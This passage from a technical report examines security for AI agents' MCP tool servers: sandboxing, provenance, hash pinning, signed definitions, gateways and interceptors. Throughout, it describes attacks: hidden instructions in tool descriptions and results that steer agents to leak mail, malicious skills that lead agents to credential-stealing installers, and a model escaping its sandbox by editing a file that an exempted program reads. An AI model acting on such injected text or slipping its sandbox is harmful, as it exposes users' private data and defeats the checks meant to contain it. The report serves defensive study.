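A mail server must be able to contact its mail provider. If the secret copies were sent through that provider, as blind copies normally are, a rule allowing no other destination would not have stopped them. A stricter proxy could decrypt each request and check the recipients, but it would need access to the user's mail and rules for which recipients are legitimate. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox does not filter content this way, even with its experimental setting for decrypting traffic turned on.

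### Isolation and usefulness

Sandboxes also break legitimate work. Docker does not run in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database software cannot connect even to an allowed address, because it does not use the proxy, and on macOS some common ways of synchronising code with a remote repository fail. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with full access. If an exempted program takes its instructions from a file in the project, the model can edit that file and then run the program outside the sandbox.

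Stronger isolation usually takes more work to set up. Anthropic rates the effort as minimal for the shell sandbox on macOS, medium for a ready-made container and high for a virtual machine.

There is less evidence on how much sandboxing hinders agents. The experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that agents can still do most coding work under strict limits, but that the work can take longer. The tasks did not test third-party servers.

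Users get fewer interruptions in return. OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents this as a main purpose of the design, since Codex can run routine commands without asking as long as they stay inside the boundary. This is probably a good trade for shell commands, because Anthropic's testers rarely rejected a dangerous one, so the prompts that sandboxing would remove were not protecting them very well.

The trade-off should be even better for many local servers, because they need less access. A coding agent may need a new tool or website at any moment, but a weather server always needs the same single address and none of the user's files. Its developer could list those needs once, and a host could apply them when the server starts. A server that controls a web browser is harder to confine, since it may have to visit any site. Claude Code and Codex nevertheless provide built-in sandboxes for shell commands,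 whose needs are hard to predict, but run simple servers outside them.

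## Provenance: who made a tool and whether it has changed

A sandbox limits what a server's code can do, but someone still has to decide which server to run and how much access to give it. Directories often try to help by marking entries as "verified". That word can refer to any of four questions:

- Who published this?
- Did they build it from the source code they point to?
- Is it still what the user approved?
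- Does it behave as described?

A good answer to one of these questions is little help in answering the others. A criminal can publish malware under a name they really control, and an honest developer's package can change because someone else changes a library it depends on.

| Question | What can answer it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this? | A registry namespace or a signature | Whether the publisher is honest |
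| Did they build it from the stated source? | A build attestation | Whether the source is safe |
| Is it still what the user approved? | Hashes of tool descriptions, pinned versions, lock files | Whether the approved version was safe |
| Does it behave as described? | Review and testing | What it does in situations that nobody tested |

The first three questions concern provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who published a component, from what source, and whether it has changed. The fourth cannot be answered by checking a signature, because a malicious author can sign a program as easily as an honest one.

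### Who published it

The protocol's maintainers run an official MCP Registry, a public catalogue that was still in preview in July 2026. It stores information about servers and checks that publishers control the names they use. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev gives two examples. To publish `io.github.domdomegg/my-cool-mcp`, a publisher must log in to GitHub as domdomegg or publish from an automated job in that user's repositories. To publish under `me.adamjones`, they must prove they control the domain adamjones.me.

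A second check connects the catalogue entry to the software. For a package on npm, the Model Context Protocol maintainers require the package's settings file to contain the name of the catalogue entry. Only someone who can publish the package can add that name, so a stranger cannot list another developer's package as their own.

These checks are useful when the user already knows the publisher. If a mail company's server appears under the company's own domain, the user can be fairly confident that the company published it. For the weather server, whose author is unknown, the user learns only that the author controls a particular GitHub account. Someone who registers a lookalike of a well-known name will also pass the checks, because they control the lookalike.

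The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers rely on others to scan the code of servers listed in the MCP registry. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. That policy is reasonable for a catalogue that other directories can filter, but it means the maintainers do not endorse a server by listing it.

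Other directories may not check much more. When OX Security submitted its test entry to 11 directories, nine accepted it. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the entry, which leaves one of the 11 unexplained. The experiment shows that these nine directories would publish an unreviewed entry, but it didn't measure how many of their existing entries are malicious.

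In October 2026 OX also published a scan of 15,465 public servers from five registries. It measured where the servers run. After removing duplicates, OX had 5,095 hostnames (the names of machines on the internet), and The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by OX's research lead, reports these findings:

- 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia.
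- 0.45%, or about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that the servers were running on personal computers.
- 2.3% no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for between $4 and $12 a year.

None of these figures measures how many servers are malicious. A server in Germany is not a warning sign for a German user, and a server in a hobbyist's home may be benign. OX concludes from its research that the marketplaces have "no guardrails and no review". Its test submissions are better evidence for that than the scan of hosting locations, which is weak.

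The expired domains are the most worrying finding, even though there are few of them. A new owner of one of these domains would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server, and users would see the same address as before. The new owner could probably also publish under the old name in the official registry, which checks who controls a domain at the time of publishing.

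### Whether it came from the stated source

Many users and reviewers judge a server by its public repository. But the package they install may contain different code, because a developer can upload any file to npm or the Python Package Index (PyPI).

Digital signatures can help connect the two. A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. In a build attestation, the service that builds the package signs a statement of which repository, source version and build script it used. npm and PyPI both support such attestations but do not require them. An attestation is better evidence than the developer's word because the developer does not sign it, although the developer still writes the build script.

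Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who exploited that gap in July 2026. The attacker impersonated the makers of an AI tool called Paperclip and created a repository with a harmless-looking program. They also uploaded a file by hand that contained code for stealing passwords and keys. The repository's automated job downloaded that file and published it to PyPI instead of building the harmless-looking program. The upload passed PyPI's login check for automated jobs because it did come from the right repository's job. An attestation could also have been accurate but unhelpful unless someone read the build script.

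Remote servers are harder to check because the user never receives a package. OX points out in The Hacker News that a remote server can run entirely different code from what is in its public repository. A reviewer who reads the hosted weather server's published source code therefore can't confirm that the server runs it.

### How pinning works

The third question is the easiest to answer automatically, at least for tool descriptions. The host needs a hash function, which turns any text into a short value that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly write a second text that has the same value as the first. Pinning then takes four steps:

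1. When the user connects the weather server, the host fetches the list of tools and shows the user each entry in full.
2. If the user approves, the host computes a hash of each entry and stores it with the server's address or launch command.
3. Each time the host fetches the list again, it recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones before the model reads anything.
4. If every hash matches, the user sees nothing. If an entry has changed or a new tool has appeared, the host withholds that entry from the model, shows the user the difference and asks again.

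The hash has to cover the whole entry, including the schema for the arguments. The schema has its own description fields, which the model also reads (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *MCPThreatHive*). The host should not identify a server by the name it supplies, because two servers may use the same name, according to the Model Context Protocol specification. The host should also compare tools one at a time, because an honest server may show more tools after the user grants it more access. A single hash of the entire list would then change even if the existing tools had not.

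The July 2026 revision made it somewhat easier to check whether tools have changed, apparently by accident. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, and every list must include a period after which the client should consider it out of date (five minutes in the specification's example). The maintainers added both rules so that hosts could store and reuse lists, but the rules also give a host a regular occasion to compare a new list with the stored one.

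Pinning passes the enforcement test because the host doesn't depend on the server's author to announce a change. Pinning would have interrupted Invariant's WhatsApp attack. Users can already add such a check themselves. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *MCP Supply Chain Security* describes mcp-warden, a tool that records what a server declares and flags any change during automated software tests.

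The disadvantage is that honest developers also edit their descriptions, so every spelling correction would prompt users again, and they already approve nearly everything. The host can't safely skip small changes, since one added sentence is enough to redirect the user's mail. In a company, an administrator could review each change once for everybody, but people at home have to review changes themselves, so the prompt should at least show them only the words that changed.

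### What pinning misses

A matching hash shows that the tool's entry is the same as before. The server may still have changed in other ways:

| What happens | Does the hash of the tool's entry reveal it? | What could reveal or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The author adds a false rule to the description | Yes | |
| A new tool appears | Yes, as an entry with no stored hash | |
| A local server's own code changes | No | A pinned package version and a hash of the package |
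| A library that a local server uses changes | No | A lock file with a hash for every library |
| A remote server's code changes | No | No check on the user's side; only limits on what the server receives |
| A tool result contains a hidden instruction | No | Data-flow control |
| The description was malicious when the user approved it | No | Review before approval |

Pinning the description would not have exposed the fake Postmark server, because the line of code that secretly copied emails did not require a change to the description. A new owner of one of the expired domains in OX's scan could likewise copy the old descriptions word for word, and every hash would match.

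A pin also protects users only if the agent enforces it. In September 2026, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI let the owner of a repository replace a pinned plugin with malicious code without any click from the user (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). AIR, the security company that found the flaw, explains in its own *Plugin4Shell* that marketplaces could not fix it, so users had to update their agents.

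### Corelight's tests of pinned servers

Fixing the version of a local server may achieve less than its users expect. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports on tests at Corelight, a network security company. James Lagermann, a director there, examined an administrator's workstation in the company's lab, where AI assistants started several MCP servers. In one week those servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

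Each server's configuration named an exact version. Although nobody changed the configuration, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages it needs) over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and MCP's own SDK.

The cause was the launcher, `uvx`, which is roughly the Python equivalent of `npx` for JavaScript. The configuration fixed the server's version. For a community-written server, the project's developers had also supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. The launcher did not use the lock file and instead selected dependencies from PyPI each time it rebuilt the server's environment, taking whatever suitable versions were available that day.

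The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, usually from a stored copy rather than a new build. But the store contained 19 builds of the same version, about one for every two days. Frequent rebuilds give a user more chances to download a hijacked package, which may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes it. In June 2026 a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through software packages, reached MCP-themed packages on PyPI.

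Zorz does not report that any of the 23 changed packages was malicious. They appear to have been ordinary updates, so the test shows only an opportunity for attackers.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each installation or rebuild. That category includes fetching dependencies once, when the user installs a program, which is common in ordinary software and much less risky than fetching them at every launch. The 35 servers were also not a random sample. Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one server with the problem, but this is an anecdote from someone whose company sells security products. Anyone can reproduce the mechanism, so it is not in doubt. The `npx` entry for the weather server shown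 earlier is even looser because it doesn't name a version.

Corelight also tested a remedy on five servers. It pinned each one to an exact version of the source, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started it without the launcher and turned off update checks. The assistants started these servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and the installed packages always matched the original list.

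Frozen software goes out of date, however. When Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched, and some of the 40 were important for security. Lagermann checks his own servers for known vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning. Few people would do that for a weather server, so waiting a few days before accepting any new release might be a better compromise for them. Researchers often find malicious packages quickly, and they took under two hours to find the two that Zenity describes.

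### Skills that changed after people installed them

The attacker in Zenity's report had much more success with skills than with packages. On 2 July 2026 they copied Paperclip's entire public repository, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. Three days later the copied skills, still identical to the originals, appeared on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel, and began to collect installs.

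On 11 July the attacker changed the skills so that they led agents to installation instructions that would download and run a program for stealing credentials. The directory entries stayed the same and kept the installs they had gained while the skills were harmless. The skills were eighth on the directory's trending list that day. Zenity noticed them on 1 August, and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of its report.

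By then the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. Zenity Labs warns that these are not separate users and that nobody knows the number of victims. Several of the skills had close to 300,000 installs each, which suggests that people usually installed the whole family at once and the directory counted each skill. If so, the number of separate installations may be nearer 300,000. Some of those would be repeats or automated installs, and some people will have installed the skills without triggering the malicious part.

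The four questions have different answers here. The publisher controlled the account, though its name was misleading. The files came from the stated repository. Anyone who had stored a hash of the skills before 11 July would have detected the change. Users who installed the skills later would have pinned the malicious version, and could have found the problem only by reading or running them.

The dangerous command was in a second document that the agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install Paperclip. Some of the skills reached this document only through another skill. A reviewer who read only a skill's main file would have found ordinary instructions. A host that pins a skill therefore has to hash every file the skill can load, as well as any other skills it refers to.

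TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a reason to publicise such findings. But Vercel and Microsoft acted on its report, and Zenity published enough technical detail for others to check it.

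### Signed tool definitions

Manish Bhatt, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Idan Habler proposed a more formal version of pinning in 2025, called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). It adds signatures and version numbers to the definitions that servers send. With ETDI, connecting the weather server would work roughly like this:

1. The author gives the tool's definition a version number, lists the permissions it needs and signs the result with a private key.
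2. The host checks the signature against the author's public key before offering the tool to the user.
3. The user approves that version and those permissions, and the host records both.
4. The author must give any later change a new version number and a new signature. When the host sees a new version, it asks the user again. If the definition has changed without a valid signature, the host rejects it.

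The last two steps resemble ordinary pinning, but the signature adds protection in two situations. The first is the initial connection, when the host has no earlier hash to compare. An impostor can copy a mail company's tool but cannot produce the company's signature. The second is when a domain expires and someone else buys it. The buyer gets the address but not the old owner's private key, so a host that stored the key would detect the change.

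But the host needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to the mail company. If it accepts whatever key the server presents at the first connection, an impostor can present their own. Some organisation has to run a directory of keys or vouch for them, and users then have to trust that organisation. A signature on a tool's definition also doesn't cover the code behind the tool. The developer of the fake Postmark server could have signed an honest description and still copied emails. And an attacker who steals a developer's key can put valid signatures on malicious versions.

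MCP had not adopted any of this by its July 2026 revision. Shen and colleagues wrote in April that the protocol did not require signing or version pinning for tool definitions, and the maintainers' list of July changes includes neither requirement. A developer can sign a package through npm or PyPI, but a host does not have to check the signature before it starts the server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, through which the maintainers set up a discussion group in June 2026, covers server identity, unsigned packages and changes after approval. The work on its agenda was at an early stage. Attested Tool-Server Admission, the proposal for checking servers before a host uses them, was a draft, and four other items were open with nobody assigned to lead them. These included what a host should do when a server's tools change after approval, and whether supply-chain protection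 belongs in the protocol, in the registry or in a separate standard.

Hosts don't need to wait for that decision. ETDI requires cooperation between tool authors, hosts and whoever manages the keys, whereas a host's developers can add hashing by themselves. Hashing would work with every existing server and catch most of the description changes that ETDI would catch. Signatures would be worth the extra effort mainly for servers that handle money or private data, where an impostor could do the most harm.

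### Whether it behaves as described

Review and testing are the only ways to find out what a server does, but neither is conclusive. A reviewer may miss a few harmful lines of code or anything the program downloads later. Zenity confirmed its findings by running the skills in an isolated environment and recording what they did. Such a test gives good evidence of harm when harm occurs, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety, because malicious code can wait for a certain date, user or request. A remote server's author can also make it behave differently for testers. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids servers from varying their list of tools between connections, but a dishonest author can ignore the rule.

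It would be much easier if servers could simply tell hosts what their tools do. Tool annotations, the optional labels mentioned earlier, offer something like this. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's article on them lists these meanings and defaults:

| Annotation | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite things | Yes |
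| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

A host can use a tool's annotations to decide when to ask for approval. It might run a read-only tool immediately and show a warning before a destructive one. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI uses annotations this way.

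A malicious author can write false annotations. The specification rightly requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but this means annotations can't help anyone decide whether to trust a server, since that decision has to come first. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised the problem during the original review, writing "I wonder how a client makes use of this flag" when nobody can trust it. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The maintainers settled on calling annotations hints and letting each client decide how to treat them.

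A false annotation can be worse than none. The defaults are cautious, so a host that follows them prompts the user before calling an unlabelled tool. But if the host skips this prompt for tools marked read-only, a malicious author can remove it by adding one line. The Model Context Protocol article says that most clients treat installing a server as a sufficient sign of trust, so this line would probably work on many of them.

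There is still a good case for keeping annotations in the interface. Most authors are presumably honest, and an accurate label on a delete tool could save a user from a mistake by the model. A company that writes its own servers can base firm rules on their labels. Hosts can also believe an unknown author who marks a tool as destructive, because a false warning only adds an extra prompt, but they should ignore a label that marks a tool as harmless until they have some other reason to trust the server.

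Hosts made little use of the labels in March 2026, when the project published its article. No client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

The March article lists five proposed additions, including labels for tools that handle secrets and for tools that return unsafe output. The most developed, by GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and sensitivity and grew out of problems they had running MCP in their own products. It could let a host detect that the agent has read untrusted content and require approval for later calls that send data out, much as the data-flow systems do. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April, adds a proposal for checks before a call and raises the question of whether tool results should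 have annotations too. All the proposals on the charter's agenda were drafts.

More labels would help honest authors describe their tools more precisely, but wouldn't stop dishonest ones from lying. A label such as `trustedHint`, another of the five proposals, is useless if the untrusted server supplies it. The project's article distinguishes a hint, which remains helpful when some servers get it wrong, from a contract, which is valuable only if it is true. It argues that contracts belong in the systems that control permissions or run the code.

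A server's statement about itself can be useful even if the host doesn't know the author, as long as the host enforces it as a limit. Suppose a weather server's author declares that it needs one network address and no files, and the host configures the sandbox to match. If the declaration is false, the server fails to work and still cannot read the user's documents. The host would still have to refuse excessive requests, such as a weather server requesting access to the whole documents folder. In contrast, the host uses `readOnlyHint` to remove a check, and nothing prevents a tool falsely marked as read-only from writing.

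## Combining the controls, and what must still be trusted

When a host turns a weather server's declared needs into sandbox rules, the host chooses the limit and the operating system enforces it. Every other control also needs to be in a suitable component, because a component can enforce a rule only if it can detect and stop the relevant event.

The operating system can stop a program from opening a file, but it cannot detect whether the text of an outgoing email came from a stranger. The host can track where that text came from, but not what a local server's code does by itself. A registry's operators can reject a package before anyone installs it but have no control over copies already running. A server can refuse requests for its own data, but this helps only if the server's author is honest.

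### A map of attacks and defences

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by which of six layers should stop them: the model provider, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, or the registry with its supply chain. For each attack, it assigns a primary defence at the earliest point where a component has enough authority and information to prevent the attack, and a secondary defence to contain the damage if the first fails.

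The registry and the approval stage are the main defence against a tool that changes after approval. But a registry can evaluate only what the author submits, so if a tool becomes malicious only after people trust it, the host is the first component that could detect the change.

The researchers then judged which of the attacks each of 13 existing defences could address, without running any of the defences. A score of 50% therefore means a defence is in a position to address half the types of attack in a layer. It does not measure how many real attacks the defence would catch.

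The best score for any single defence was 100% at the registry, 50% at the server, 50% on the network connection, 44% at the model, 38% at the host and 36% at the client. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that protection is thin at the host, the network connection and the registry. Their figures support this for the first two, since ten of the 13 defences scored zero on the network connection. The conclusion about the registry is hard to reconcile with the 100% score, which belongs to the product ToolHive. However, ToolHive appears to defend against none of the registry attacks in the study's own attack-by-attack grid, so the percentages are best read as rough impressions.

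Some of the gaps also arise because the study covers only defences made specifically for MCP. Ordinary web encryption already protects a remote connection against most eavesdropping and tampering, but the study doesn't count it. The study credits none of the 13 defences with preventing control-flow hijacking, in which misleading results change the agent's sequence of calls. ACE and CaMeL address this directly by fixing the plan before any model reads untrusted text, but neither was among the 13.

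The study's more general point holds up better. Developers have often put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, for example by scanning descriptions, even though another component was better able to stop the attack.

### Gateways

A gateway is a proxy between hosts and servers that applies policy to every message. A company might install one so that all its employees' agents follow the same rules and their records are kept in one place. The NSA notes that organisations can add many of its recommended controls through proxies and firewalls, without waiting for changes to the protocol.

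A gateway looks like one large server to the host. It collects the tools of all the servers behind it and selects which ones to show the model. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways, which differ in how they handle two tools with the same name, among other things. This difference affects security because, as the NSA warns, a hostile server can use a shared name to override a legitimate tool.

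*Mandato* (2026), a design for one such proxy, shows what a gateway needs to enforce its rules. All tool lists, calls and results must pass through it. The servers must accept connections only from the gateway, which proves its identity with a certificate, so that an agent cannot bypass it. It must also "fail closed", blocking any call it cannot finish checking. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that the services behind a gateway should keep their own permission checks.

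The rule about certificates works for a company's own servers. A public weather server accepts connections from anyone, so the company would instead have to block its agents from contacting outside servers directly. A gateway can't replace a sandbox, since a local server's code can read files without sending any message through the gateway.

The main drawback of a gateway is that it must also be trusted. The mail server handles the user's mail and the weather server receives place names, but the gateway can read both. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a deployment in which employees install one connector and use the company's single sign-on to reach every server behind the gateway. This is convenient and probably safer than hundreds of separate set-ups, but whoever controls the gateway or the sign-on system may be able to reach all those servers.

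Attackers have already exploited one such component, the open-source gateway LiteLLM. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw let any logged-in user run commands on the gateway's machine, because two functions for previewing an MCP server accepted a complete launch configuration, including the command to run. OX Security had criticised the same pattern in other products, but companies may install LiteLLM partly for security. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what the proxy centralises, including model-provider keys, authentication, safety filters and audit logs. An attacker who took over the machine might have been able to steal the keys and alter the logs.

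### Interceptors

Each gateway and host has its own way of adding checks, so a company that changes products may have to write them again. In April 2026 the MCP project set up a working group to standardise such checks as "interceptors". The project's *Interceptors Charter* defines two kinds, validators, which accept or reject a message, and mutators, which change it. Either can run inside the host, beside it as a separate program, or on a remote machine.

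*Interceptors for MCP* (Degiorgio and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a message containing a US social security number. A validator would block the message, and a mutator would replace the number with "[REDACTED]". Degiorgio and Chan work at the financial data company Bloomberg, and Degiorgio is one of the working group's leads.

When data leaves, mutators run before validators, so the validators check the text that will be sent. When data arrives, validators run first, so rejected text doesn't reach the mutators. Validators can run in parallel, but mutators must run one at a time because each may change what the next one receives.

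*Building Trust Into the Protocol*, an Agentic AI Foundation report on another Bloomberg talk, describes the benefit as controls that apply "deterministically at the protocol layer". This guarantees that a check runs, but the check itself may be unreliable. A validator can always limit the weather server's location field to 60 characters, but one that uses a model to look for prompt injections will miss some, even if the host runs it every time.

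Interceptors are also unfinished. The Model Context Protocol security group's charter calls them "the primary enforcement point for runtime security decisions", but the proposal was still a draft when the working group started. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a record from a project that already intercepts MCP traffic, reports that a refined version replaced the original proposal on 22 April. Interceptors would be a protocol extension, and extensions are optional under the project's rules (Alexander, 2025, *Extensions*), so a host could conform without interceptors. The group also will not settle how a host asks for approval, because its charter excludes hosts' internal workings.

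### A complete design for the three-server assistant

The controls are easier to judge together in one design. Suppose one person uses the assistant at home with the mail company's own server, the local file server and the local version of the weather server. A policy author also has to write the rules, and might be the host's developer, a security company or a skilled user.

| Control | Where it sits | Setting |
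|---|---|---|
| Installation | Host and operating system | The weather package and its libraries are exact versions, installed once from a lock file with hashes |
| Sandboxes | Operating system | The weather server can reach the weather service but no user files; the file server can reach the documents folder but no network |
| Mail permissions | Authorization server and mail server | The usual token can only read mail; sending requires another token, which soon expires |
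| Tool entries | Host | The policy author's own description replaces the weather author's; the host pins the entries of all three servers |
| Data flow | Host | The planning model reads only the user's request and the tool entries; results stay in labelled variables |
| Fixed refusals | Host | Nothing derived from mail or documents may go to the weather server, and no prompt offers an exception |
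| Approval | Host | The user sees the recipient and the full text before the assistant sends mail that the data-flow rules do not already permit |
| Log | Host | The host records every call and decision where no server can change the record |

Replacing the weather tool's description keeps everything the weather author wrote from reaching the planning model. This is practical because the server has one simple tool. For a server with fifty tools, it would be a lot of work, and the policy author might introduce mistakes.

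The fixed refusal is needed even if the host limits the location field to a list of real places, because a misled model could encode information in its choice of place. One choice from 10,000 places carries log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits of information. A six-digit password-reset code contains about 19.9 bits, so two innocent-looking weather requests could reveal it. Under the refusal, the host blocks any place name that came from an email, even if it is on the list.

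The same rule blocks some useful requests. If the user asks for the weather in the city where Ben has arranged a meeting, the assistant cannot pass on the city from Ben's email, so the user has to type its name.

The design has no gateway, because a home user with three servers would gain little from another program that can read everything. A company with hundreds of employees could reasonably add one. No host described so far includes the whole design, so a developer would have to assemble it.

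### Four failures

The table shows what the design would do in four cases, assuming that the host and operating system work correctly.

| Failure | What stops the harm | What only limits it | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather server is hostile from the start | The sandbox blocks access to files and passwords; the replacement description keeps out hidden rules; the fixed refusal keeps mail and documents from the server | Labels stop a forecast from choosing later calls, but its text can still mislead a summary | False forecasts, and the places the user asks about |
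| The weather server changes after approval | Hashes reveal a new tool entry, package or library | The sandbox confines harmful code that was already in the approved version | False forecasts after the change |
| The honest mail server returns hostile text | The read-only token blocks sending; when sending is possible, the data-flow rules block a leak unless the user approves it | The prompt gives the user a chance to notice a false address | False statements, and summaries that leave something out |
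| The user approves everything | Sandboxes and fixed refusals still apply, because they involve no prompt | Expiring tokens shorten the danger; the log helps afterwards | Private mail or documents sent to the wrong person, and changed tool entries |

In the first case, most of the protection comes from not giving the weather server access to anything worth stealing. The same limits would have stopped the fake crypto-exchange servers, as long as their victims had not granted wider access.

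Changes after approval are harder to catch completely. Shen and colleagues describe servers that load their main code from another machine each time they run, so the code can change while the package and its hash stay the same. The network rule would block this download unless it came from the permitted weather address. A user of the hosted weather server would have no such protection against code changes, but the fixed refusal would still keep private text from the server's author.

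Token scopes and data-flow rules protect against a hostile email. Sandboxing and provenance don't help, because the mail server is honest and unchanged. If the user has just asked the assistant to send mail, they have already supplied the second token, so only the data-flow rules still protect them.

The last two failures are much worse together. In the earlier example of the forged message from Ben, the host would detect the untrusted address and show it in a prompt. If the user approves the prompt without reading it, the attacker receives the document.

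A stricter policy could refuse all recipients outside the user's address book. That would stop this attack, but the user could no longer write to anyone new through the assistant. For most people, asking the user to confirm is probably better, as long as such prompts are rare. The design keeps them rare by refusing the most dangerous flows and allowing harmless calls, both without asking.

### What is still trusted

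The design still depends on these people and components:

- The host's developers, whose code applies the labels, keeps untrusted text from the planning model, stores the hashes and shows the prompts.
- The operating system's developers, whose code enforces the sandboxes and keeps servers from changing the host.
- The policy author, who decides which data is private, which addresses each server may contact and what each tool does.
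- The identity provider, which signs the user in and issues tokens, and the mail company, which checks those tokens and already holds the mail.

The planning model must also interpret the request correctly, since accurate labels will not prevent unintentional errors. The user must make sensible decisions at the remaining prompts.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of security rules for agent software, is unusually open about such dependencies. It treats the host, the identity settings, the approval channel and the policy engine as trusted. It also relies on adapters, the code that connects the system to each service, to declare accurately what a call will do and which resource it will reach. If a file called `notes.txt` is actually a link to a password file, a rule based on the name alone would protect the wrong file. The benchmark's system does not sandbox these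 adapters, and the paper rejects calling them "partially trusted" because that would hide how much depends on them.

Without the controls, the user would also have to trust the weather server's author, and the maintainers of every library it uses, with the whole computer. Anyone who could email the user could try to influence what the assistant does. The user already had to trust the host, operating system, identity provider and mail company. Relaxing the two assumptions removes many strangers from the list of trusted parties and adds one new role, the policy author.

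The remaining components are also easier to check. A tester can connect a hostile server to the host and see whether forbidden calls go out. The policy for three servers fits on a page or two, and an expert can read it before anyone relies on it. Nobody can examine every future email or every update to thousands of public servers.

But the components that must still be trusted matter more. Most of the controls in the design sit wholly or partly in the host, so they are less independent than a reader might assume from the number of rows. A malicious extension like the one in Cursor's marketplace could disable several of them at once, and a single bug could affect everyone who uses the same host. Relying more on these components is still worthwhile, because an attacker would need a flaw in one of a few closely watched programs instead of one careless installation or one persuasive email. It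 also makes prompt updates to the host more important.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's advice

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS, with contributors from companies such as Anthropic, Google and IBM. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists 34 threats, classes 19 of them as conventional security problems, and recommends several layers of defence. Some of the recommendations pass the enforcement test used for the specification, because they work even if the server is dishonest and the model has been misled. Others advise people to be careful but give no component a way to enforce this.

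| Recommendation | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Issue narrow, short-lived tokens that only the intended client can use | Yes, through the authorization server and an honest data server |
| Run servers that use files, commands or the network in a sandbox | Yes, through the operating system |
| Pin dependencies by hash and block unsigned code | Yes for changes and the signer's identity; no for the signer's honesty |
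| Lock the host's settings so that approval prompts stay on | Yes for the prompt; no for the user's attention |
| Collect logs centrally, for example at a gateway | Yes for messages that cross the gateway, but a log does not block anything |
| Treat all AI-generated content as untrusted | Only if something like data-flow labels restricts what the content can cause |
| Give each tool one clear purpose | Partly; a server's developer can offer one fixed database query instead of accepting any command |
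| Make security messages clear and unambiguous | No; this restates the principle of informed consent |

CoSAI recommends an OAuth extension that can restrict a request to particular resources or tool arguments, which is narrower than today's usual scopes. A token for sending one message to one address would come close to the narrow capability described earlier, but the mail company would have to support such tokens.

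CoSAI is also firmer about isolation than many product guides. It warns against treating an ordinary container as a strong security boundary and suggests adding stronger sandboxes.

CoSAI's weakest advice concerns hostile text from benign servers. It recommends strict formats that separate instructions from data, and software that detects prompt injections. A format check can confirm that the location field contains text, but not whether that text came from the user or from a private email. The controls CoSAI describes do not include labels that stay with data as it moves between tools, so an organisation that adopted every control could still be open to the third failure in the table.

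CoSAI advises preferring a server run by the service itself, such as GitHub's server for GitHub data. This removes an intermediary, but users must still trust the service provider, whose own software can expose their data. CoSAI cites a May 2025 incident in which a flaw in the AI features of Asana, a work-management company, allowed data to cross between customer organisations, affecting up to 1,000 of them.

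For hosted servers, CoSAI also recommends remote attestation. The server runs in a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot access, and the hardware reports a measurement of the code. A client can refuse to connect if the measurement is not the expected one. This could reveal a change in a hosted server's code, which pinning a description cannot do. But a reviewer has to decide which measurement belongs to safe code, and the client has to trust that reviewer and the chip's manufacturer. CoSAI acknowledges that attestation does not protect against vulnerabilities in the approved code or against some physical attacks. For a simple server, such as a weather server, running the package locally in a sandbox would usually be easier.
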